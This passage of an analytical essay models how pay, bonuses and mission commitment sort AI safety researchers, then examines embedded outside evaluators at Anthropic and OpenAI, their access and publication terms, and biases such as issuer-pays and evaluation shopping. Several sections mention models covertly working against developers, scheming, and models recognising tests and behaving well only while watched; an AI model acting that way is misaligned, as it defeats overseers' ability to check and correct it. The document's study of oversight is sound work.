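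If A pays $450,000 a year, B pays $600,000 and *m* is $300,000, the cut-off is the $150,000 pay gap divided by *m*, or 0.5. Of five researchers with θ at 0.1, 0.3, 0.55, 0.7 and 0.9, the first two join B. The other three join A, and each gives up $150,000 a year.

If B raises its pay, a researcher leaves A once that pay exceeds $450,000 + $300,000θ, so the least committed leave first. The researcher at θ = 0.55 leaves when B's pay passes $615,000, the one at 0.7 at $660,000, and the one at 0.9 at $720,000.

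If B stops at $690,000, A loses two of its three researchers, but its average θ rises from 0.72 to 0.9. B's average also rises, from 0.2 to 0.41, because its new researchers care more about A's mission than its existing ones do. Both developers could truthfully claim a more committed safety staff, although no researcher's views have changed.

Colleagues can make people leave in clusters. Suppose that each colleague who moves to B makes it worth another $50,000 a year to those still at A. B can then attract two researchers by paying a little over $615,000. The researcher at 0.55 moves for that salary, and her move makes B worth a little over $665,000 to the one at 0.7, who follows. The last researcher stays because B is worth about $715,000 to her and she would want $720,000. An outsider who saw the two resignations might conclude that both people had lost faith in A, when one of them was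 following a colleague. Andrea Vallone now reports to Leike at Anthropic, though that alone doesn't show that she moved because of him.

Besley and Ghatak's full model also covers how hard people work. A worker who cares about the result needs a smaller bonus to work hard, so good matching also saves the employer money on bonuses. But they warn that matching can entrench "bureaucratic conservatism" and make an organization resist change. Managers at an AI developer who wanted to drop a safety commitment might well make this complaint about their staff.

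Anthropic has a strong reputation for safety, yet its advertised minimum pay for alignment work is $55,000 above OpenAI's. The theory might lead one to expect the developer with the most attractive mission to pay the least. This gap doesn't refute the theory, because a fast-growing company runs out of its most committed applicants and has to pay more to hire less committed ones. In the example, A would need to pay more than $510,000 to hire the researcher at 0.3. Once A pays at least as much as B, the cut-off is zero or below, and anyone who cares about the mission at all will join. So the more a safety-minded developer pays, the less an outsider can infer about its employees' commitment to the mission from the fact that they work there.

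Governments can't match private salaries, so Lazzaro thought that a chance to do good might be their best pitch to AI experts. At a hypothetical government salary of $150,000, against B's original $600,000, the cut-off for θ would be 1.5, above its maximum of 1. Even a fully committed researcher would turn the government down unless she valued its mission at more than $450,000 a year.

### Bonuses for what an employer can measure

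In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), Holmstrom and Milgrom considered workers with several tasks, some easier to measure than others. If a school pays teachers for test scores, for example, they have a reason to drill pupils for the test and neglect their curiosity, which the scores don't measure. An AI developer can see whether a model shipped on time and how it did on benchmarks, but it sees much less of the effort that goes into safety work.

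Take a researcher who works 50 hours a week, of which she spends *s* on safety and *c* on making models more capable. She enjoys both. The first hour of either is worth about $50 to her in satisfaction, and each further hour is worth a dollar less. On a flat salary she spends 25 hours on each, because at that point the last hour of safety work is worth as much to her as the last hour of capability work. Then her employer adds a bonus worth *k* dollars for every hour of capability work. She shifts her time until

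50 − *s* = 50 − *c* + *k*.

Since *s* + *c* = 50, this gives *s* = 25 − *k*/2. A $20 bonus cuts her safety work to 15 hours, and a $50 bonus cuts it to zero. She still works 50 hours and ships more, so she looks like an excellent employee.

Holmstrom and Milgrom show that an employer may do best to pay a fixed wage, even if it can measure some of the output well and workers respond strongly to bonuses. An employer can also split the work, paying bonuses to people who do the measurable tasks and a fixed salary to those who do the rest. Paying for safety results is less promising than it sounds, because a developer that paid for each flaw found would probably get a long list of minor flaws.

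This problem could arise in the senior safety scientist job that DeepMind advertises. The scientist designs the methods that make Gemini models safe and takes them from research to production. The bonus target is 25% of salary, or about $65,000 to $91,000 a year at the advertised salaries. The effect depends on what earns the bonus, which DeepMind doesn't specify in the advertisement. If the bonus rewards prompt shipping, it pulls effort away from slow checks, though it may do no harm if managers also reward someone for holding back a bad release.

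Benabou and Tirole (2016), in *Bonus Culture*, explain why competing employers might offer large bonuses even though they distort people's work. Suppose a strong engineer ships ten features a year and a weaker one ships four, but employers can't tell them apart when hiring. The weaker one can earn $300,000 elsewhere. A company wants to offer strong engineers $400,000, but if it simply raises the salary, weaker ones will apply too. So it pays a salary *F* and a bonus *b* per feature, such that

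*F* + 10*b* = 400,000 and *F* + 4*b* ≤ 300,000.

Subtracting the second condition from the first gives 6*b* ≥ 100,000, so the bonus must be at least about $17,000 per feature. If competing offers then raise the strong engineer's pay to $600,000, the same calculation gives a bonus of at least $50,000 per feature and a salary of at most $100,000. The minimum bonus triples even though the value of each feature hasn't changed.

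According to Bénabou and Tirole, larger bonuses draw more effort away from long-term investment, risk management and cooperation. A single dominant employer would cause a different harm by making bonuses too small so that it could keep more of the gains. In an earlier version of their paper, Bénabou and Tirole (2013), total welfare first rises and then falls as competition for workers increases. They suggest that caps on bonuses could restore some balance, though caps would introduce other distortions.

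The published pay for safety jobs doesn't fit this theory well. If competition drove up bonuses, the companies that pay most should advertise the largest bonuses. But DeepMind, which pays the lowest base salaries in the table, is the only one of the three to state a bonus target, and Anthropic, which has the highest minimum salary for alignment jobs, mentions no bonus. Equity may have replaced bonuses, but one employee among thousands can barely affect the value of her shares, so they give her little reason to skip a safety check, although they matter more when employees act together.

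### Can a researcher tell which developer means it?

In the cut-off example, the researcher knows what A's mission is worth. In reality she has to guess whether A will stick to it. If she gives that a probability of *p*, the mission is worth *pm*θ to her and the cut-off becomes (*w*ʙ − *w*ᴀ)/(*pm*). With B's pay back at $600,000 and *p* at 0.6, the cut-off rises from 0.5 to 0.83, so only the researcher with θ = 0.9 stays at A. The cut-off would be the same if everyone trusted A fully and B raised its pay to $700,000.

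Mission statements are little help in estimating *p*, because a developer that cares much less about safety than others can easily write the same things. DeepMind commits in its advertisement to "ensuring safety and ethics are always our highest priority", and Anthropic tells applicants that it wants AI to be safe and beneficial.

A commitment that limits what managers can do is better evidence. Lazzaro points to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and can dismiss directors who fail to uphold its mission, though it was unclear how this would work in practice. Former colleagues who already work at a developer may be a better source than any document.

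Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* reports that Anthropic's reputation for safety helped draw Jacob Coxon there from OpenAI in 2026. He knew more about AI developers than most applicants do, but he resigned within the year. He may have overestimated Anthropic's commitment to safety, or he may have judged it correctly and decided that no developer could do this work responsibly. His criticism of both employers fits the second explanation slightly better.

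Staff may also see a commitment weaken after they join. When Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, he wrote that people there "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". The Decoder, in *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure*, connected these pressures to the company's need to raise billions of dollars, its acceptance of money from authoritarian regimes, and its work with the Department of Defense. Sharma named none of these in the passage The Decoder quoted.

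People don't seem to sort themselves neatly among AI developers by mission. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has worked against AI regulation and opposed Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress in New York who defended states' right to pass AI safety laws. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) reported that OpenAI's top-donating employees gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and groups backing him. At Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, workers and executives backed the same side. Top donors aren't typical employees, and many of them may not work on safety, but their donations suggest that plenty of people at OpenAI share Anthropic's politics and haven't moved there.

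Unvested shares or higher pay may keep them at OpenAI, as the cut-off would suggest. Some of them may also care more about making a difference than about working with people who agree with them. Such a researcher might choose the developer she trusts less, because it has fewer people like her. She could even accept a pay cut to go there, the reverse of what the simple model implies. Dylan Scandinaro's move from Anthropic to OpenAI is consistent with this motive, but also with wanting a senior, well-paid job.

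### Staff who can leave

Researchers who can't judge a developer's commitment to safety in advance may still be able to enforce it once they work there. The developer needs them and its competitors would hire them, so managers who break a safety promise risk losing people they can't easily replace. A researcher who could find another job within weeks also has less to fear from objecting.

The cut-off gives a rough idea of how strong this discipline is. Suppose A's managers quietly drop a safety commitment and *p* falls from 1 to 0.6, with pay at the original $450,000 and $600,000. A would then have to pay an extra $51,000 a year to keep the researcher at 0.55 and an extra $24,000 to keep the one at 0.7. The most committed researcher would stay without a raise. Breaking the promise would cost A $75,000 a year, which is not much for a company that will pay a single pretraining engineer up to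 $850,000. The cost would be higher if the two researchers were irreplaceable, or if hundreds of others felt as they did.

Equity further lowers the pay A needs to offer to keep the researchers. If leaving meant forfeiting shares worth $60,000 a year, both would stay without a raise, though they would be unhappy.

After the departures of 2024, OpenAI disbanded Leike's team instead of giving it the promised resources, which shows how little leaving can achieve. The company's later offer for a head of preparedness may have been partly a response to such losses, but its models had also become more dangerous by then.

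Staff's threats to leave were most effective in November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to go to Microsoft unless the board reinstated him, and within days he was back. Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted to remove him, later accused him of giving the board inaccurate information about safety processes, Lazzaro reported, while two later directors said they had found him forthcoming. Many employees were also waiting to sell shares in a deal that the crisis had put in doubt. They may have made the threat out of loyalty to Altman, to keep their team together, or for the money. In any case, they used their power against the board that was supposed to oversee management, which left management stronger.

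## Who evaluates which developer, and who sets the terms?

A safety researcher who no longer trusts her employer can leave, and competitors will want to hire her. An outside evaluator has less choice, because it needs the consent of the company it examines to do its most useful work.

METR seems to have the widest reach of any evaluator. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists tests that METR has run in partnership with OpenAI and Anthropic on their models since March 2023. It also lists tests of the Chinese model families DeepSeek and Qwen, which METR ran without their developers. xAI has given METR access and free tokens, the units in which developers measure model use.

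Early in 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a joint exercise that led to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company gave METR its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, and unpublished information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote a public report on all four. METR says Amazon has also taken part in a pilot assessment.

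The British and American governments test AI systems through the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They first tested a model together before its release in 2024, when they evaluated an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation by US, UK AI Safety*. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed voluntary agreements with the American body. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes how CAISI got early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and later found two new security flaws in it. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research and both government bodies among its outside testers.

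In the table, "n.r." means "not researched". An evaluator with that entry for a developer may well test that developer's models, so the table does not show that Mistral gets less outside scrutiny than Anthropic.

| Evaluator | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI | DeepSeek, Qwen | Microsoft, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | embedded | embedded | joint exercise | joint exercise | gives access and tokens | tested without the developers | n.r. |
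| Apollo Research | n.r. | embedded | n.r. | n.r. | n.r. | n.r. | n.r. |
| Transluce | n.r. | embedded | n.r. | n.r. | n.r. | n.r. | n.r. |
| Goodfire | investor; testing n.r. | embedded | n.r. | n.r. | n.r. | n.r. | n.r. |
| SecureBio | reviews part of a risk report | n.r. | n.r. | n.r. | n.r. | n.r. | n.r. |
| Faculty (Accenture) | embedded, terms unsettled in October | n.r. | n.r. | n.r. | n.r. | n.r. | n.r. |
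| Irregular | security tests | security tests | n.r. | security tests | n.r. | n.r. | n.r. |
| UK AISI | voluntary tests | voluntary tests | n.r. | n.r. | n.r. | n.r. | n.r. |
| US CAISI | voluntary tests | voluntary tests | n.r. | n.r. | n.r. | n.r. | n.r. |

### Anthropic's three tiers

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Six days later Anthropic announced its first partner, Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business. Faculty will test Anthropic's models, partly by red-teaming, or deliberately trying to make them misbehave. Anthropic pays for this work, and it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years, according to The Straits Times. Anthropic announced this budget before the terms were settled, and in October the two companies were still working out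 what Faculty's staff could see and how they would report it.

METR, which takes no money from Anthropic, has much more specific terms. Anthropic gives six METR staff access to its systems and encourages employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. The comparison is generous, since METR is there by invitation and a bank can't remove its inspectors.

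METR is so far the only evaluator in the top tier of a three-tier system that Anthropic is building. NDTV gives the terms:

- In the first tier, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- In the second, they get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic may redact material, and they may challenge the redactions in public.
- In the third, they get access like an employee's, with similar publication rights to the second tier.

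The step from the first tier to the second probably matters most to the public, because at that point Anthropic gives up its power to block a report. SecureBio, which is still in the first tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterwards, so SecureBio has a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic while it writes the review.

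Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models operate and establish a working relationship. This policy has some merit, since a newcomer could misread what it sees or accidentally leak a secret. But newcomers are also the least able to bargain for better terms.

METR had already shown that it would criticize Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in the company's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, it objected to Anthropic's reliance on a small staff survey. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR deeper access than any other evaluator had. This is encouraging, but it is only one case, and Anthropic would have looked bad if it had shut out the best-known evaluator after a critical review.

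Anthropic had also let METR check its redactions before. When it published a report in early 2026 on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, it gave METR the unredacted version, and METR (2026) judged the redactions on four criteria. Readers couldn't see the redacted passages, but they could learn whether METR, which had seen them, thought the redactions were reasonable.

Anthropic doesn't seem to apply one standard of independence to every evaluator. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reported that evaluators must be independent of the developer, for example by owning no shares in it and receiving no funding from it. METR meets the funding condition, but Anthropic pays Faculty, which may or may not bias Faculty's findings.

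### OpenAI's four agreements

Under the agreements that OpenAI announced on November 16, each assessor has a particular job. Apollo Research will investigate whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions. It will assess four claims, which Mowshowitz quotes: that training did not give models an incentive for such subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. For the first stage, Apollo gets selected models, training data, checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training), records of flagged behaviour, and conversations with researchers.

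METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. METR sets its own priorities within that run. The two organizations have provisionally agreed on a further test of OpenAI's monitoring. Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests OpenAI runs in the later stages of training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

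Goodfire will use interpretability tools to monitor OpenAI's models during training and help find faults. It will share its findings mainly with OpenAI's researchers and publish some of them. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work, which seems right. Such work may make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives the public much less information than an assessment written for outsiders.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

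Under a separate rule, Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it, which the agreement calls attestation, or Apollo establishes it independently. This would apply, for example, if an engineer told Apollo that her team had skipped a safety test. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a claim, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

The more often OpenAI refuses for innocent reasons, the less readers can learn from a refusal. Suppose Apollo asks for ten attestations, four of them embarrassing and six harmless. If OpenAI refuses the four embarrassing ones and one harmless one that involves a trade secret, it is hiding bad news in four of its five refusals. If it refuses three harmless ones along with the four, the proportion falls to four in seven. If it refuses all ten, readers can't tell from a refusal whether an attestation is embarrassing.

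These terms are better than the ones OpenAI gave outsiders in the summer. From July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers, and the devices they used stayed in the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary, which OpenAI had the right to redact, and METR and Redwood could not disclose the redactions.

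| Arrangement | Access | Who pays | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | like an employee's | METR | METR, with narrow redactions it can dispute |
| Faculty at Anthropic | unsettled in October | Anthropic | unsettled in October |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | narrow, for a review of one chapter | not established | Anthropic must approve |
| Apollo at OpenAI | selected models, records and staff | not established | Apollo, subject to redaction and attestation |
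| METR at OpenAI | one large training run | METR | METR, subject to redaction |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own alignment tests | not established | Transluce, subject to redaction |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | models' inner workings during training | not established | mostly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |
| METR's joint exercise with four developers | most capable internal models | METR | METR, with company approval of non-public facts |
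| UK AISI and US CAISI | early access to some models | governments | not established |

### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

The November agreements don't provide the "employee-like access" that Altman had promised, at least in any ordinary sense. OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo may talk to. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio. The safety researcher Sydney Von Arx pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work.

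OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and have a way to get statements about things they learn informally. Its head of frontier assurances, Lama Ahmad, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. She may well be right about the depth, but the critics' complaint is that the access is too narrow. An assessor who sees everything about one training run can answer a hard question about that run, while an employee who reads Slack and talks with colleagues hears about problems that nobody thought to put in a contract.

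METR had proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff. Employees are presumably more candid when their employer doesn't know about the conversation, and OpenAI's rules make such conversations difficult. Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI dismissed in October, called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. He has a grievance against OpenAI, but he was METR's contact there and knows how such access works.

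OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which it had signed at the end of September, and didn't mention Altman's pledge. The accord is one page long and doesn't specify how independent assessments should work, so it is much easier to satisfy than the pledge. Mowshowitz took the omission as a sign that OpenAI was retreating from the pledge, though he hoped the pilot would lead to something better.

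### What the developers asked for in private

Reuters reported on the negotiations behind these terms in an article that The Indian Express carried. In September Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". Two people familiar with the talks said Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict editorial control as late as October 5. By October 8 Anthropic had apparently become more flexible with some evaluators, and a week later it announced METR's terms.

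Both companies objected to this account. Anthropic said it did not describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, their conclusions and what they published. OpenAI said it wanted the right only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. The two people spoke anonymously, so outsiders can't check how far each company moved. But Reuters also saw an existing contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. It therefore matters a great deal who decides what is confidential, because the details of how a company trained a model may be both a trade secret and the best evidence of a risk.

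The companies also worried that evaluators could carry secrets to competitors. One proposal was to have a developer's employees watch the embedded teams as they worked, which would protect secrets but make private interviews almost impossible. A second proposal was to prevent evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

Developers have some reason to be nervous, because their evaluators are small organizations that hold information many people would like to steal. METR's *Updates* mentions two security incidents at METR earlier in 2026. Attackers stole a key for accessing public models and later probed METR's publicly accessible infrastructure, although METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

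### If an evaluator could serve only one developer

The effect of the proposed ban depends on whether "evaluator" means a person or an organization. A ban on individuals would change very little, because someone who works full time inside Anthropic can't also work full time inside OpenAI. A ban on organizations would make METR choose between the two companies. No such ban seems to apply to METR now, since it was already inside Anthropic when OpenAI announced its agreement.

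Evaluators specialize, so a banned organization is hard to replace. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of the model's ability to work autonomously, deceive its overseers, plan laboratory work and attack computer systems. Few organizations could run all of these tests well.

Suppose three developers each want assessments of deception, biological risk and computer security, and one specialist organization covers each subject. Each organization has twelve staff, and an assessment takes four people four months. If each organization sends a team to every developer, all nine assessments are finished in four months. If each can serve only one developer at a time, the nine assessments take a year. The other eight people at each organization could join the team already at work, but the larger team would have to finish each assessment in about six weeks for all nine to be done in four months.

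If there are *D* developers and only one evaluating organization for each subject, exclusivity cuts the share of assessments that can run at once from 1 to 1/*D*. This makes an evaluator's expertise almost as rival as a researcher's working hours. A developer could therefore keep a good evaluator away from its competitors by giving it access on exclusive terms.

Apollo Research argues that detecting scheming, where a model pursues hidden aims, takes different skills from building models and isn't something developers compete on. An outside organization can therefore bring specialists together to work across several developers. Apollo adds that this only works if outside assessment becomes normal practice, because one cooperative developer can't give the specialists that range of work.

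Exclusivity would also make comparisons harder. METR could run the same exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI early in 2026 because it worked with all four. If four evaluators had each examined one company, readers would have struggled to tell whether differences between the reports came from the developers or the evaluators.

An evaluator with only one client is also easier to pressure, because losing that developer would leave it with no clients, whereas an evaluator with four could continue with the other three. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". However, an evaluator in high demand could agree to work only with whichever developer offers the best access. METR might benefit from such an arrangement, but a newcomer with no reputation would lack the bargaining power.

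A milder way to protect secrets is a cooling-off period, in which an evaluator who finishes at one developer waits before starting at a competitor. With four-month assessments and no wait, a team can complete three a year. A two-month wait reduces that to two a year and an eight-month wait to one, although the team could spend the wait testing public models. It isn't clear whether any of OpenAI's four agreements contains such a period.

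### Staff, money or access?

How many assessments an evaluator can carry out depends on whichever resource runs out first. Let *H* be the staff-months it has available, *M* its money, and *A* the number of assessments that developers will allow. If each assessment takes *h* staff-months and costs *m*, the number it can complete is

*n* = min(*H*/*h*, *M*/*m*, *A*).

More money does nothing for an evaluator that is waiting for permission to enter.

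METR probably isn't limited by money. In August 2026 it reported commitments of around $71 million from the previous six months. Apollo's assessment at OpenAI takes six people four months, or 24 staff-months. At an assumed $500,000 a year per evaluator, that costs $1 million, so METR's new commitments would pay for about 71 such assessments. METR has other projects to fund and may need the money to last several years, but even a quarter of it would cover 17. METR says its supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the UK AI Security Institute. It refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, which rules out some wealthy people who care about its work.

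In its early years, METR thought developers' reluctance to share access and information was a bigger obstacle than its own capacity or expertise, though it admitted that it couldn't promise to test every leading developer's models at short notice. It also asked people not to describe its 2023 work on GPT-4 and Claude as audits. It had done that work under non-disclosure agreements, with neither the right to publish its findings nor enough access for a proper evaluation.

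At Anthropic, the limit has eased considerably. METR supplied six people once the two sides agreed on terms, which suggests that the terms had been the obstacle. At OpenAI, access still seems to matter more than staff. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days there investigating the Hugging Face attack but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. Twice as many investigators would not have helped while the records were missing. When drafting their report, they also considered the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents, so the need for future access affected how they wrote about this one.

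Even one evaluator with good access can find new vulnerabilities. In March, METR reported that one staff member had found several after spending three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems. Two researchers also found new ones in the summer exercise at OpenAI.

Evaluators' access to models may become more important as models get better at recognizing tests, because a model that can tell it is being tested might behave well until the test is over. Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators therefore need deeper access, including to models' inner workings. Hiring more people to run the same tests from outside wouldn't solve this problem.

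METR would quickly run short of staff if other developers followed Anthropic. It would need 30 people to place six at each of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, in addition to those who do its other research. It would have to recruit many of the 30 from the same small group of people that developers want to hire.

An evaluator can have enough of a resource without controlling it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) separates authority over an evaluation's design from authority over the infrastructure it runs on, such as computing power, funding and access to models. The paper counts a philanthropic grant as the evaluator's own because nobody can withdraw it at will during the funded period, but it counts credits from a provider as only partly the evaluator's. In the twelve African evaluation projects it examined, evaluators who controlled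 the design but not the infrastructure were never more than partly independent.

Their cases differ greatly from METR's work at Anthropic, but the distinction applies. METR chooses its questions and raises its own money, while Anthropic owns the laptops and the models. Dependence on developers' resources is common even among evaluators that refuse payment. AVERI, Miles Brundage's auditing organization, took no compensation for an audit involving Google DeepMind and refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives. But it accepts credits for using models from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

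### OpenAI's approach to Goodfire

A developer can also get an evaluator to itself by buying it. In the summer of 2026, while OpenAI was trying to understand how its models had caused security breaches, Altman and other leaders spoke several times with Goodfire, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese account of the same report, adds that a senior OpenAI manager proposed either an acquisition for more than $5 billion or another commercial arrangement. Investors had valued Goodfire at $1.25 billion in February, according to Silicon Valley Daily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026), so OpenAI would have paid more than four times that valuation.

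OpenAI did not acquire Goodfire. Goodfire's managers reportedly thought the company might be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several AI developers. The profit motive thus kept an evaluator available to OpenAI's competitors. A sale would have gone further than the proposed ban on working for two developers at once, because it would have been permanent and OpenAI would have owned Goodfire's tools as well as its researchers' time.

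Goodfire's plan creates a different problem because the company hopes to sell to the developers whose models it examines. The AI researchers who signed September's public letter wanted evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with frontier developers, and by that standard Goodfire looks more like a supplier than an independent evaluator. Anthropic also invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025, its first direct investment in another start-up. The investment is small, but it makes OpenAI's main rival a shareholder in one of OpenAI's assessors.

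### When several developers share a contractor

When developers share an evaluator, one mistake can affect several of them. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic are competitors, but all three hired Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models. ITPro identified Irregular as the source of misconfigurations that led to incidents at all three. The developers may share the blame, since they supplied the models and had their own reasons to check the arrangements.

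Sharing a contractor makes developers' incidents more likely to happen together, but it doesn't necessarily cause more of them. Suppose each contractor independently has a 5% chance in a given year of making a serious mistake in how it sets up tests. If three developers use three separate contractors, the chance that at least one developer has an incident is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, and the chance that all three do is 1 in 8,000. If they share one contractor and its mistake affects all of them, both probabilities are 5%. The expected number of incidents is 0.15 a year in both cases.

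If an outside evaluator such as METR uses tests that miss some kind of dangerous behaviour, it will probably miss that behaviour at every developer it examines, and each developer may be reassured by the others' clean results. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against letting a handful of organizations control oversight. Having several evaluators examine the same question would help, provided that they use different methods.

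One advantage of a shared contractor is that after an accident it can correct the mistake for every client at once, whereas separate contractors might each have to discover the same problem themselves. Separate contractors could learn from one another's accidents, but only if their confidentiality agreements let them describe what went wrong.

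## Does choosing and paying one's own evaluator bias the result?

A company that issues bonds usually chooses and pays the agency that rates them. Economists call this issuer-pays, and it has partly spread to AI. Anthropic pays Faculty to evaluate its models. Apollo Research says in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that it generally asks the organizations it works for to pay a fair market price. METR accepts no payment, but developers still decide whether to give it access.

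When a developer chooses and pays its own evaluator, the evaluator has a reason to go easy because it wants to be hired again, but it also wants people to believe its next report, which discourages leniency.

### When honesty pays

Suppose an evaluator has found something bad and is considering a favorable report anyway. Let *g* be the future business it keeps by being lenient, *V* the future business it loses if someone discovers the leniency, and *d* the probability of discovery. Leniency gains *g* and costs *dV* on average, so honesty pays when

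*dV* > *g*.

Suppose an evaluator has ten clients, each worth $2 million in future profit. An honest, unfavorable report would lose it one client, so *g* is $2 million. If its leniency were discovered, all ten would leave, so *V* is $20 million. Leniency is therefore more profitable than honesty only if the chance of discovery is below 10%. At 5% the expected loss from leniency is $1 million, but at 15% it is $3 million, more than the evaluator would lose by being honest.

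If one client accounts for $12 million of the $20 million, honesty toward that client pays only when the chance of discovery is above 60%. On these assumptions, the break-even probability equals the client's share of the evaluator's future business. An evaluator with a single client would at best break even financially by being honest, and only if discovery were certain.

Real developers may not drop their evaluator after every unfavorable report. If a developer does so after only half of them, *g* and the break-even point both fall by half. Many evaluators would also refuse to write a false report at any price. But an evaluator can usually be lenient without writing one, by choosing a milder adjective or deciding not to run another test, and hardly anyone outside could prove that it did so to please the client.

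An evaluator who understates a risk is especially unlikely to be caught when the risk is of a rare disaster. The evaluator might have evidence suggesting a 1% yearly chance of a serious accident but report 0.1%. In 99 years out of 100, no accident happens and the report looks fine. Even an accident wouldn't prove much, since one-in-a-thousand events do occur. To catch the evaluator, somebody would have to go back over the evidence, most of which is confidential.

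### Shopping among honest evaluators

A developer can bias the result even if every evaluator is honest, by commissioning several assessments and publishing only the most favorable one. This practice is known as evaluation shopping.

Suppose each assessment equals the truth plus an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. The errors average zero, so no evaluator is biased. For three assessments, the gap between the highest and the lowest is half the sum of the three pairwise gaps. The difference between two such errors has an average size of 2σ/√π, so the expected gap from highest to lowest is

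½ × 3 × 2σ/√π = 3σ/√π ≈ 1.69σ.

By symmetry the highest lies half that distance above the truth, or about 0.85σ. With five assessments the figure is about 1.16σ.

For example, suppose a model's safeguards block 90% of harmful requests, σ is 4 percentage points, and a customer requires a score of at least 92%. The model should fail.

| Assessments commissioned | Average of the best score | Chance that the best score reaches 92% |
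|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 31% |
| 2 | 92.3% | 52% |
| 3 | 93.4% | 67% |
| 5 | 94.7% | 84% |

If customers knew that the developer had commissioned three assessments, they could correct the published score, on average, by subtracting 3.4 points, but customers who see one report and assume it was the only one have no reason to adjust the score. The number of assessments therefore matters as much as the published score, and it is much easier for the developer to hide.

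The bias shrinks if evaluators make the same mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.75, the best of three results exceeds the truth by only 0.42σ on average, because each additional evaluation mostly repeats the first. AI evaluators who use similar tests probably do have correlated errors, which reduces the gain from shopping among them but means they may all be wrong in the same way.

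There seems to be no public case of an AI developer suppressing an outside assessment and publishing a more favorable one, though a confidentiality agreement would hide it. Developers also have few evaluators to choose from currently, since for some subjects only one or two organizations have the necessary skills. Shopping for a favorable evaluator will become easier as the field grows. Brundage and colleagues want the field to grow quickly, and they also want standard terms of engagement that prevent such shopping.

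### When competition among raters makes ratings worse

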